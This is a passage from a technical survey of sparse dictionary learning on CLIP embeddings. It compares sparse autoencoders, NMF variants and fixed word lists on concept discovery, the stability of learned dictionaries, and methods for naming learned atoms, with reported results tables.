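Pach and colleagues also changed atoms inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures by passing CLIP's tokens to a language model. They trained an SAE on tokens from CLIP's 22nd layer, set one atom to a chosen value in every token, and rebuilt the tokens. This could insert the atom's concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it, without changing the language model. However, the test used CLIP's inner tokens rather than its final embeddings.

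### Finding bias in a dataset

In ConceptScope, Choi and Lim use an SAE to study datasets. They learn its atoms from ImageNet with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, then sort them into three types for each class. Target concepts are needed to recognise the class, context concepts accompany it, and bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in that class. For sea turtles, the shell would be a target concept. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater, so the beach is a bias concept.

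ConceptScope identifies target concepts by using each atom's map to mask parts of the image. It measures how much the CLIP cosine similarity between the image and the class name falls when the concept's region is hidden, and how much remains when only that region is visible. It averages the two and labels the atom a target if the average is well above the mean for that class. It labels a remaining atom a bias if the atom's average weight is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

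ConceptScope recovered the known background bias in Waterbirds. Choi and Lim also report that its SAE weights predicted labels better than the automatic captions used by other methods, on six datasets covering objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions.

These results are useful for auditing data but are only indirect evidence about CLIP's reasoning. Masking a region of the picture tests whether that region matters, but the region may contain more than the atom's concept. Changing the atom's weight, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did, tests the atom itself.

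### Atoms that serve one modality

An SAE trained on both images and text might be expected to learn one "dog" atom for pictures of dogs and for the word. The Kempner Institute researchers found that this rarely happens. They gave each atom a modality score:

average weight on images / (average weight on images + average weight on text)

An atom with an average weight of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.9. In CLIP and the three similar models studied, almost all atoms scored close to 0 or 1.

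The modality gap is a likely explanation. An SAE has only one offset b₀, which can't match both the image mean and the text mean. If b₀ lies halfway between them, the atoms must supply a shift in one direction for images and in the opposite direction for text. Separate atoms for images and text can include these shifts in what they add to the reconstruction.

But the Kempner Institute researchers found that many atoms that respond to only one modality are almost perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text. This is possible because an atom's encoder column may differ from the atom itself and can include the direction of the modality gap. The dictionary may then contain two similar "dog" atoms, one for pictures and one for captions.

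To find such pairs, the researchers defined a bridge score. For an image atom i and a text atom j, it is

(average of wᵢ on an image × wⱼ on its caption) × (cosine between the two atoms)

The score is high if two atoms are active for matching images and captions and point in similar directions. High-scoring pairs help explain how CLIP can match images with text even though the SAE uses separate atoms for the two.

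The encoder seems to influence how many atoms images and text share. On CLIP embeddings of COCO, Costa and colleagues found that standard SAEs also split their atoms by modality, but MP-SAE learned many atoms with intermediate modality scores. They suggest that MP-SAE's first steps capture the modality-specific part of an embedding, leaving a residual that images and text have in common. If so, centring each modality separately before training, as SpLiCE does, might also help a standard SAE learn shared atoms.

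An SAE trained on one modality can also reconstruct the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with equal coefficients. The one trained on images reconstructed captions with a cosine similarity of 0.988, and the one trained on captions reached 0.993 on images. However, these codes had well over 1,000 active atoms, so the result doesn't show that images and captions share concepts.

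LLaVA-NeXT, which combines vision and language differently from CLIP, shows a similar split. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined 5,000 atoms of an SAE trained on one of the model's inner layers. They labelled 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and only 132 as both. The number labelled as both depends on how closely an atom's visual and textual descriptions must agree. It was 223 with a looser threshold and 23 with a stricter one.

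*SAVERA* (2026), a method for connecting vision and language models, is designed to produce atoms shared by images and text directly. It uses one encoder for both but separate decoders, and trains each image's code to match its caption's code. For decomposing CLIP's image embeddings, it is simpler to train on images alone, so that no atoms are used for text.

### Building sparsity into CLIP

*Sparse CLIP* trains a new CLIP model with sparse outputs, which avoids both the encoder's approximation and most of the pressure towards one-modality atoms. The outputs are the code, so nothing has to be reconstructed. Because they are non-negative, the dot product between an image and a caption adds up only the coordinates that are active in both. A matching image and caption can therefore have a high cosine only if they share active coordinates, so training encourages them to do so, whereas an SAE's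 reconstruction loss does not.

The large version has 55,296 output dimensions, 72 times as many as its ordinary counterpart, and was trained for about six passes over 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In smaller tests, extra dimensions improved accuracy only when a ReLU made the outputs non-negative. The ReLU also worked better than TopK or an L1 penalty, apparently because those two methods made the outputs very sparse before the model had learned much.

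The minimum allowed temperature controls the sparsity. Two models with minimums of 1/50 and 1/40 had 0.66% and 0.47% of their outputs active, or about 365 and 260 coordinates per input. These counts are much lower than the Matryoshka SAE's, but still far too high for a person to read every active coordinate.

Accuracy was close to that of an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data:

| Test | Ordinary | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
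|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six ImageNet-style tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The losses in the last two rows may come from a focus on each picture's main subject, since COCO captions often mention several things. For comparison, reconstructing the CLS token with Prisma, an existing SAE for a smaller CLIP model, cut ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%.

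*Sparse CLIP* also measures the similarity between pictures that activate the same coordinate or atom. On ImageNet, the average cosine between such pictures was 0.559 for the sparser model and 0.519 for Prisma's SAE, compared with 0.485 for the whole dataset. The sparser model scored higher, but Prisma's SAE had about 916 active atoms per picture. A closer comparison would use an SAE trained on the final embedding of the same large model, with a similar number of active atoms.

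## Whether a learned dictionary is unique and stable

A decomposition can be arbitrary because a dictionary may allow several codes for the same embedding, or because several dictionaries may fit the same set of embeddings. Using a fixed word list as the dictionary avoids only the second problem. K-SVD, NMF and sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries, so they are subject to both.

### When a dictionary allows only one code

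The earlier condition for recovering a sparse code, k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, guarantees that at most one code with k or fewer active atoms rebuilds a given embedding exactly. Suppose two different codes did. Subtracting one from the other would give at most 2k atoms whose weighted sum is zero, so these atoms would be linearly dependent. But the table of cosines between any 2k atoms has 1s on its diagonal and no absolute value above μ elsewhere. The condition on k is equivalent to (2k − 1)μ < 1, so each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and the atoms must be linearly independent. Valentin and colleagues note that orthogonal matching pursuit also finds the right code under this condition.

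An overcomplete dictionary can't have a coherence of zero. The Welch bound gives the lowest possible value for m atoms in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √[(m − d) / (d(m − 1))]

For 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is 0.043. Even an ideal dictionary of that size guarantees a unique code only up to 12 active atoms, and a typical SpLiCE code has more. At a coherence of 0.9, the guarantee covers only one active atom. Cutting the dictionary to 4,096 atoms hardly helps, because the bound stays close to 1/√d.

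This worst-case guarantee is pessimistic, partly because one pair of near-identical atoms determines μ for the whole dictionary, even for images that use neither atom. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,072 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active atoms per example. For any dictionary of that size, the guarantee covers at most 16 active atoms. Yet when they ran Lasso on each example with a dictionary that an SAE had learned almost correctly, the weights had a correlation of 0.975 with the true ones. Random atoms are nearly perpendicular, so the result may not hold for atoms that point in similar directions, such as those for similar breeds of dog.

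### What non-negative weights add

Banning negative weights can rule out alternative codes. For example, if the atoms are "dog" = (1, 0), "beach" = (0.6, 0.8) and "dog on a beach" = (0.8, 0.6), a photograph whose embedding is exactly "dog" can also be coded as 2.86 "dog on a beach" minus 2.14 "beach". If weights must be non-negative, the only exact code is "dog" alone.

Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky proved a general version of this in 2008. It requires a vector h that has a positive dot product with every atom, so that all the atoms lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Any non-negative code for z then satisfies

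w₁(h·d₁) + … + w_m(h·d_m) = h·z

The right-hand side is the same for every code, so all non-negative codes have the same weighted total. If one of them is sparse enough, it is the only non-negative code, even among codes that use more atoms. How sparse it must be again depends on how much the atoms overlap. The ordinary condition on k rules out only other sparse codes.

Ordinary NMF meets the requirement, since a vector of ones works as h. SpLiCE's centred word list fails it because the word vectors, with suitable positive weights, sum to zero, which would be impossible if they all had positive dot products with h. Centring therefore removes this guarantee, although it helps SpLiCE with the modality gap. A dictionary that contains an atom and its opposite also fails, since those two sum to zero.

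### When the data determine the dictionary

Two learned dictionaries can differ harmlessly, such as in the order of their atoms, or they can contain different concepts. Ordinary NMF with two atoms can rebuild the earlier cup-and-book pictures, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), exactly only if its atoms are the cup and the book. If the pictures are instead (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), it can rebuild them exactly from the pure cup and book, from the first two pictures, or from many pairs in between. All of these dictionaries give zero error, so the error can't show which one is right.

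Separable NMF resolves this by assuming that every concept appears alone in at least one example, and by choosing its atoms from the examples themselves. If the assumption holds, the atoms are the outermost examples, and the data determine them. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy it, since a dog always appears with some background, though CRAFT's crops come closer. SpLiCE similarly assumes that a single word expresses a single concept.

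Semi-NMF allows more possible dictionaries because its atoms can have negative coordinates. Even for the first set of pictures, the atoms (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) give exact non-negative codes. Sparsity rules them out, because the picture of the cup alone would need two active atoms instead of one.

The minimum number of examples needed to learn a sparse dictionary grows with the square of the number of atoms, according to a 2016 analysis by Jung and colleagues that Valentin and colleagues cite, so going from 1,024 atoms to 4,096 raises the minimum sixteenfold. The minimum also rises in proportion to the noise, which here includes everything in an embedding that a sparse sum can't represent. The analysis assumes normally distributed weights, half of them negative, so it is only a rough guide for non-negative codes.

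### When training misses a dictionary that the data determine

Two runs may also disagree because training failed, even though the data would have been sufficient. Artificial data can separate the two explanations. Choi and colleagues generated a million examples for each of several dictionary sizes in 768 dimensions, again with about 60 active atoms. They then matched each learned atom with a true one and averaged the cosines. These are the results when all atoms were equally common:

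| True atoms | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| about 6,000 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| about 9,000 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| about 12,000 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

Recovery also got worse when some atoms were much more common than others, as concepts in photographs are. Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, recovered the atoms and weights almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so accurate recovery was possible from these data.

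ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning) replaces the SAE's encoder with a non-negative Lasso problem for each example. It refits the active weights without the Lasso penalty, then updates the atoms by gradient descent. An extra term pushes apart atoms that are very similar and active together. These steps make the method close to sparse semi-NMF with a refit. Improving the codes after training an SAE helped little when the SAE had already learned the wrong atoms.

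On two vision and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries agreed across runs 17.6% better than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its codes agreed 35.9% better. The true dictionary is unknown for these models, so agreement has to serve as a proxy for correctness. It was a good proxy in the artificial tests, where agreement between dictionaries had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms.

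### Stability across training runs

To measure stability, researchers train the same method twice with different random seeds and pair up the atoms so that the average cosine is as high as possible:

stability(D, D′) = max over pairings π of (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ·d′_π(i)

A score of 1 means every atom has an exact counterpart. Unrelated dictionaries score slightly above zero because the pairing selects for chance similarities. For two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the score would be roughly 0.1.

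Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, compared autoencoders with versions of NMF on several vision models, running each method four times. The table shows their results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms learned from DINOv2, with about 10% of the atoms active. The last column is 1 minus the average cosine between an atom and the nearest real activation. RA-SAE is their own method.

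| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Coherence | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.838 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.560 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.999 | 0.087 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 | 0.060 |

The TopK and JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct best among the existing methods but are the least stable. Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that half the atoms recur and half are new, although the same average could arise if every atom recurred imperfectly. They found a similar pattern when they changed 5% or 10% of the training data instead of the seed.

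NMF's high stability scores don't show that its dictionary is useful, since a dictionary of 2,000 copies of the mean embedding would be perfectly stable and useless. The stable dictionaries in the table are somewhat like this. A single direction accounts for about 19% of the atoms' total squared length in semi-NMF's dictionary and about 17% in RA-SAE's, compared with 0.7% in the TopK SAE's. Atoms that point in similar directions are easier to pair up, which may explain part of the stability.

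Neither Fel and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested K-SVD, so its stability on embeddings is an open question. DB-KSVD's near-duplicate atoms are a reason to check it.

### Tying atoms to the data

RA-SAE stands for relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder. It keeps the usual encoder but builds each atom from real data, as convex NMF does. With the atoms as columns, the dictionary is

D = CA + Λ

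The columns of C are 32,000 cluster centres that k-means finds in the training data, and they stay fixed. Each column of A holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each column of CA is a weighted average of cluster centres. The correction Λ lets each atom move a short distance, at most δ, away from its average. Without Λ, the method is called A-SAE.

Fel and colleagues suggest why this makes training more stable. In an ordinary SAE, a gradient step moves an atom by the sum of two terms, one that pulls it towards the embeddings that use it and one that depends on the current atoms, and therefore on where they started. Requiring atoms to be averages of real data limits how far the second term can move them.

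They also prove a bound on how much two archetypal dictionaries can differ, but it is too loose to show stability. For identical training data, the bound is 2√m times the norm of the whole data matrix. Any two dictionaries whose atoms are averages of data points differ by at most 2√m times the length of the longest data point, which is smaller. The evidence for stability therefore comes from the experiments.

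The improvement in those experiments may come partly from the starting dictionary rather than the constraint. In the published code, A starts as an identity matrix and Λ as zero, so the initial atoms are the first cluster centres. If the runs shared their centres, they also started from the same dictionary. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from those centres would show how much of the improvement comes from the constraint.

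Tying atoms to the data has several costs:

- It requires k-means on the whole dataset first, and 2,000 atoms need 64 million mixing weights, compared with about 1.5 million numbers for a free dictionary of 768-dimensional atoms.
- Clustering can blur rare concepts. With one CLIP embedding for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, a cluster centre would average about 40 pictures.
- Atoms with a cosine of 0.97 are almost interchangeable, so a dictionary can be stable while its codes remain ambiguous.

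The constraint seems to help find real concepts. Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of collages, each showing four objects out of 9 to 20 possible ones, and learned one atom per possible object. They tested how accurately the best atom for each object detected it. On embeddings from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, A-SAE scored 0.960, compared with 0.829 for the TopK SAE, 0.836 for semi-NMF and 0.764 for convex NMF. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the number of possible objects. Convex NMF's low score also shows that averaging real data alone isn't enough to find these concepts.

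A second test measured how closely atoms match the directions a classifier uses for its classes. For a vision transformer and 4,000 atoms, the average cosine was 0.23 with the TopK SAE, 0.31 with A-SAE and 0.36 with RA-SAE at δ = 1. But the best δ varied between models. For a ConvNeXt classifier and 512 atoms, RA-SAE at δ = 1 did worse than the TopK SAE.

### Common atoms recur, rare ones do not

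A dictionary's average stability can be low even when its most used atoms are stable. The Kempner Institute researchers trained five SAEs with 4,096 atoms each on SigLIP2. Stability across all atoms was only 0.16, barely above the level for random directions. Among the 512 most used atoms from each run, which carried about 99% of the total weight, it was 0.92. These atoms also stayed fairly similar when the researchers changed the proportion of images to text in the training data.

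This helps with describing a dataset's main themes but not with finding unusual concepts. An atom for a rare dog breed has a low average weight even if it is strongly active in every picture of that breed. The unstable part of the dictionary is therefore where one would look for fine distinctions that a word list lacks.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each atom has a similar counterpart in another run. They found that stable atoms account for most of the reconstruction, while each unstable atom has little effect on it. This is another reason two dictionaries can have the same error but different atoms.

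The artificial data suggest that unstable atoms aren't just noise. Separate runs could recover the same small subspace but divide it into different atoms. For example, one run might describe dogs with the atoms "black" and "large", while another uses "large and black" and "small and black". An explanation based on the whole group of atoms could then be reproducible even if the individual atoms are not.

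### Comparing learned atoms with labelled concepts

A stable dictionary can still have meaningless atoms, so Rocchi and colleagues compare the atoms with labelled concepts. These concepts come from a concept bottleneck model, which predicts them from an embedding and then predicts the class from them. Each concept has a direction v in the embedding space. If v lies in the dictionary's concept cone, it can be rebuilt as a sum of atoms with non-negative weights. To test this, they code v over the learned atoms with the same non-negative Lasso that SpLiCE uses for images. Coverage is the share of the concepts' total squared length that the rebuilt versions retain.

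A concept v can lie inside the cone even if no atom points towards it. For example, two atoms slightly to either side of v can rebuild it exactly. The other measures therefore compare individual atoms and their codes with the labelled concepts. The table gives the scores of a trained TopK SAE and one with random weights, for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Measure | What it compares | Trained | Random |
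|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Concept directions and the cone of atoms | 0.013 | 0.914 |
| Alignment | Single atoms and single concepts, by direction and by activity across images | 0.343 | 0.134 |
| R² | Concept scores and their linear prediction from the codes | 0.763 | 0.204 |
| F1 | The 20 strongest atoms and the 20 strongest concepts for each image | 0.172 | 0.047 |

The random SAE has much higher coverage because its atoms spread over more of the space, so high coverage alone is not evidence of good concepts. The trained SAE does better on the other three measures, although both SAEs have a low F1. Comparison with a random SAE matters because trained atoms don't always look better than random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found no sharp difference between the two in some layers of CLIP.

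Rocchi and colleagues ran these tests on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2, but not on CLIP. For CUB, a dataset of bird species, the reference was 168 attributes labelled by people. For ImageNet, it was 3,545 concepts from an automatic annotation system, so a match there partly reflects agreement between two models. No type of SAE scored best on every measure. On CUB, SAEs with ReLU or JumpReLU had high coverage, while archetypal SAEs had the best F1 for two of the three encoders.

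They also report a "sweet spot" with a moderate number of active atoms and about twice as many atoms as dimensions. Their figures only partly support this. On CUB, F1 mostly falls as more atoms become active, from 0.099 to 0.074 for ResNet-50, although they say it improves. For the vision transformer on ImageNet, coverage was 0.013 with twice as many atoms as dimensions, 0.041 with four times and 0.763 with eight times. This increase contradicts their claim that coverage levels off beyond twice the number of dimensions, but it doesn't show that the larger dictionary is better, since random atoms also raise coverage.

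The scores vary little between seeds. For the vision transformer, the trained SAE's R² had a standard deviation of 0.0009 over three runs. This is consistent with the view that dictionaries from different runs can express the same content with different atoms.

### What a fixed word list settles

SpLiCE uses the same atoms in every run and solves a convex problem, so the random seed has no real effect on the result. Fixed atoms also make codes comparable. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* can compare weights before and after training because "dog" refers to the same atom both times. With a learned dictionary, this comparison would require keeping the atoms fixed or matching the old atoms to the new ones.

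Someone still has to choose SpLiCE's word list, and another reasonable list may give a different explanation. Adding words slightly changes the existing atoms, because it shifts the mean that SpLiCE subtracts from each word's embedding. The code can also be sensitive to small changes in the image or the penalty when several words have similar embeddings.

The stability of a fixed word list doesn't show that CLIP organises images by those words, because a fixed set of random directions would be just as stable. The words have the advantage that people know what they mean, whereas a learned atom still needs a name, even if it recurs in every run.

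## How learned concepts are given names

K-SVD, NMF and sparse autoencoders learn atoms that are directions without names, unlike SpLiCE's atoms, which are words. Researchers work out what a learned atom stands for by finding the word closest to it, by describing the images in which it is most active, or by matching a whole set of atoms to a set of names at once.

### The nearest word

The simplest way to name an atom is to embed every word in a list with CLIP's text encoder and choose the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the atom. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (*Discover-then-Name*, 2024) justify this by noting that a code with one active atom reconstructs only that atom. The atom is then like the embedding of an image that contains only one concept, and CLIP already compares images with text by cosine similarity.

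The modality gap can cause an atom to get the wrong name. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates: one for dogs, one for what photographs have in common, and one for what texts have in common. The word "dog" is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the word "flickr" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A pure dog atom, (1, 0, 0), has a cosine of 0.6 with "dog" and 0 with "flickr". But an atom that includes part of the image mean, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), has a cosine of 0.36 with "dog" and 0.48 with "flickr", so it gets the name "flickr".

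The part that all images share can cause this error, because some words lie closer to it than others. The part that all texts share adds the same amount to every word's cosine, so it doesn't change which word is nearest. One remedy is to centre the image embeddings before learning the dictionary. Another is to remove each atom's component along the image mean, which turns the second atom into (0.6, 0, 0) and makes "dog" the nearest word again.

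A variant of this procedure feeds the words through the encoder and picks those that activate the atom most. *Sparse CLIP* names its coordinates this way, since they respond to both images and text. A coordinate's top words and images usually agree, but one coordinate's top images show British currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities.

This variant suits an ordinary autoencoder less well, because most of the autoencoder's atoms respond to only one modality. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, train on matching pairs to encourage shared atoms. They give images and texts separate offsets and add a penalty, Σᵢ√(zᵢ² + wᵢ²), where z and w are the codes of an image and its caption. If each code has a single weight of 1, the penalty is 2 when the weights are on different atoms and about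 1.41 when they are on the same atom.

Kaushik and colleagues report that more atoms then respond to both modalities. They also prove that a dictionary split by modality can always be extended to give matching images and texts overlapping codes. But the extended dictionary has an extra atom for every pair in the data, so the proof has little relevance to dictionaries of a practical size.

### Discover-then-Name

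Rao and colleagues used nearest-word names to build a concept bottleneck model in three steps:

1. Train a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on CLIP embeddings of CC3M. For CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, the dictionary has 8,192 atoms, eight times the number of dimensions.
2. Name each atom after the nearest of the 20,000 most frequent English words.
3. Train a linear classifier on the codes, with a penalty that keeps its own weights sparse.

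The atoms and their names stay the same for every dataset, and only the classifier changes. Each class score is a weighted sum over the atoms, so a reader can see how much each named concept contributed. For two pictures of junkyards, "corrosion" contributed most, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other.

The table compares the model's accuracy (%) with that of a linear classifier on CLIP features and with the best result from other concept models. Those models use concepts selected separately for each dataset.

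| Encoder | Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP features | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Discover-then-Name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Best rival | 72.2 | 52.7 | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP features | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Discover-then-Name | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Best rival | 79.3 | 52.6 | 95.7 | 81.2 |
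| ViT-L/14 | CLIP features | 83.9 | 55.6 | 98.0 | 87.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Discover-then-Name | 83.6 | 55.6 | 98.1 | 86.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Best rival | 84.0 | 55.2 | 98.0 | 86.4 |

Discover-then-Name is more accurate than every rival method in 8 of the 12 comparisons and stays within 3 points of the classifier trained on CLIP's features. These accuracies don't measure how well the names fit the atoms. Discover-then-Name's classifier uses only the weights, so shuffling the names among the atoms would leave every accuracy unchanged.

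### Whether the names fit

To test the names, Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 15 atoms and, for comparison, 9 coordinates of the raw CLIP embedding. For each one, people saw the name and 12 of the images that activated it most. They rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it.

The atoms scored higher than the raw coordinates on both questions. People found an atom's images less consistent when the cosine between the atom and its name was low, so a low cosine is a useful warning sign. Some atoms had consistent images but a poor name. The study included only 15 of the 8,192 atoms, too few to show how common such errors are.

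A second test used SUN Attributes, a dataset of scenes labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues named each atom after one of these attributes, dropped atoms that matched their names poorly, and merged atoms that had the same name. They compared each image's active concepts with its true labels using the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct concepts divided by the number of concepts in either list. If an image has three attributes and the model finds two of them plus a false one, the index is 2/4, or 50%.

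The average was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% for taking the cosine between the image and each attribute's text embedding. Comparing the image directly with the word is therefore a better way to check for a known attribute than using a named atom.

The most convincing test used Waterbirds. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on a version in which every bird matched its background, and kept only five concepts per class. They used the names to sort the concepts into birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks") and others ("forest", "clic", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing"), then removed one set or the other.

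| Concepts kept | All test images | Land birds on water | Water birds on land | Land birds on land | Water birds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 98.6 | 93.3 |
| Bird concepts | 89.4 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| Other concepts | 60.8 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 95.0 | 85.8 |

Random names would not have separated birds from backgrounds, so this result shows that the names were roughly right. It does not establish that the "crow" atom responds to crows rather than sparrows.

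Many naming errors come from the word list, because the procedure always returns a word, even if the right one is missing. Two atoms shared the name "bridges" until Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, which gave each atom its own name. When they instead removed "bridges", the atoms were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those types.

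Other names can mislead because they are nearly right. An atom called "bros" responds to pairs of people, but also to pairs of dogs, rats or cats. "Canoeing" was the top concept for a picture of a lagoon with no canoe in it. The atom may stand for calm water, or CLIP may associate lagoons with canoes, and it is impossible to tell which from the name alone.

### Describing the strongest images

A person or multimodal model can also name an atom by describing what the images with the largest weights on it have in common, instead of comparing the atom with words. This needs a collection of coded images but no text encoder, and the label can be a whole phrase.

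In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use this procedure in a concept bottleneck called PCBM-ReD. They train a separate autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of each dataset and collect the top 20 images for each atom. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision describes each image without naming its class. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then turns the 20 descriptions into ten candidate phrases, such as "bird with ruffled feathers", and rates each phrase's relevance to the task from 1 to 10. Only phrases that score above 6 remain.

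The method then embeds the phrases with CLIP's text encoder and greedily selects a set whose weighted sums reconstruct the image embeddings well. It codes every image over these text embeddings by orthogonal matching pursuit, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the reconstructed embedding. The final dictionary therefore consists of text embeddings, as in SpLiCE, and the method uses the autoencoder's learned atoms only to help produce the list of phrases.

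These are some of its accuracies with ViT-L/14. LaBo is a rival whose concepts come from a language model that hasn't seen the images.

| Dataset | CLIP features | PCBM-ReD | LaBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.9 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR100 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| CUB (bird species) | 84.5 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 64.0 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 83.2 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
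| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 95.0 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| Average of 11 datasets | 87.4 | 87.0 | 85.7 |

PCBM-ReD also beats Discover-then-Name with the ResNet-50 encoder, by 88.6% to 87.6% on CIFAR10 and 70.0% to 67.5% on CIFAR100. Its zero-shot accuracy is almost identical to CLIP's, and both average 69.7%.

Accuracy is high because Gong and colleagues allow at least 650 non-zero weights, positive or negative, per image, and the embedding has only 768 dimensions. As with SpLiCE's 512-word codes, high accuracy with that many weights is little evidence that the concepts are good. Accuracy nearly levels off at 300 phrases, which is still too many to read for each image.

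In a user study, 39 volunteers rated whether the top phrases for correctly classified images named visible features, described the image faithfully and had a causal link to the prediction. PCBM-ReD scored higher overall than LaBo and a version of PCBM-ReD without the rating step, though LaBo did better on food. The study tested whether the explanations were plausible, not whether each phrase described the atom it came from.

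The rating step may hide what the atoms represent. The language model is prompted to give lower scores to unrelated backgrounds, so if an atom responds to the water behind ducks, the phrase "calm water" is likely to score low and be dropped. This makes the explanations read more sensibly, but someone looking for CLIP's shortcuts would want to keep such phrases.

The top images also show only the strongest responses. If an atom is active in 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, 20 images are less than 0.2% of those it responds to. For Parekh and colleagues' "bulldog" atom, a description based on a few bulldogs would miss the toy dogs.

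Several properties may occur together even within the top images. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two atoms that are active in nearly the same parts of nearly the same bird pictures. One tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is, but a description of the top images would probably be the same for both.

A language model still writes a fluent label in such cases. PCBM-ReD's top phrase for one picture of a Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", which describes the breed poorly.

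### Matching atoms and names one to one

Choosing each atom's name separately can give several atoms the same name. One-to-one matching avoids this by assigning all the names together to maximize the total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every combination.

Suppose atom A has a cosine of 0.9 with "dog" and 0.8 with "wolf", while atom B has 0.85 with "dog" and 0.3 with "wolf". The nearest word for both is "dog". One-to-one matching picks the assignment with the highest total cosine, so A is named "wolf" and B is named "dog", for a total of 1.65 rather than 1.2. The names are distinct, but A does not get its nearest word. If there are as many names as atoms, every atom gets a name, even if the name fits badly.

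*SCoCCA* combines this kind of matching with a learned dictionary and Lasso coding. It learns its atoms by canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in image space and text space along which matching pairs vary together. It starts from centred embeddings and computes

M = Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2)

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the image and text embeddings, and Σ_XY holds the covariances between the two. An SVD, M = Q_X S Q_Yᵀ, gives the directions in order of correlation, and the atoms are the columns of Σ_X^(1/2) Q_X. Since there can't be more of them than dimensions, the dictionary is never overcomplete.

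The atoms don't have names yet. *SCoCCA* computes the mean image embedding of each labelled class, such as "beagle", and uses the Hungarian algorithm to match these means with atoms. Because it compares atoms with images rather than words, the modality gap doesn't affect this step, but the method needs labelled images. It then uses the Lasso to code each new image with this dictionary and, unlike SpLiCE, allows negative weights.

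The experiments used 500 ImageNet classes and ViT-L/14. One test of the names is how far a classifier's probability for an image's class falls when the weight of that class's concept is set to zero.

| Measure | SCoCCA | SpLiCE | NMF on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in class probability | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Zero-shot accuracy (CLIP: 0.75) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Cosine reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
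| Share of squared weight in the ten largest weights | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

The large fall in probability suggests that the matched atoms represent their classes. SpLiCE does worse partly because its other words still describe the object, as "dog" and "puppy" do after "beagle" is removed.

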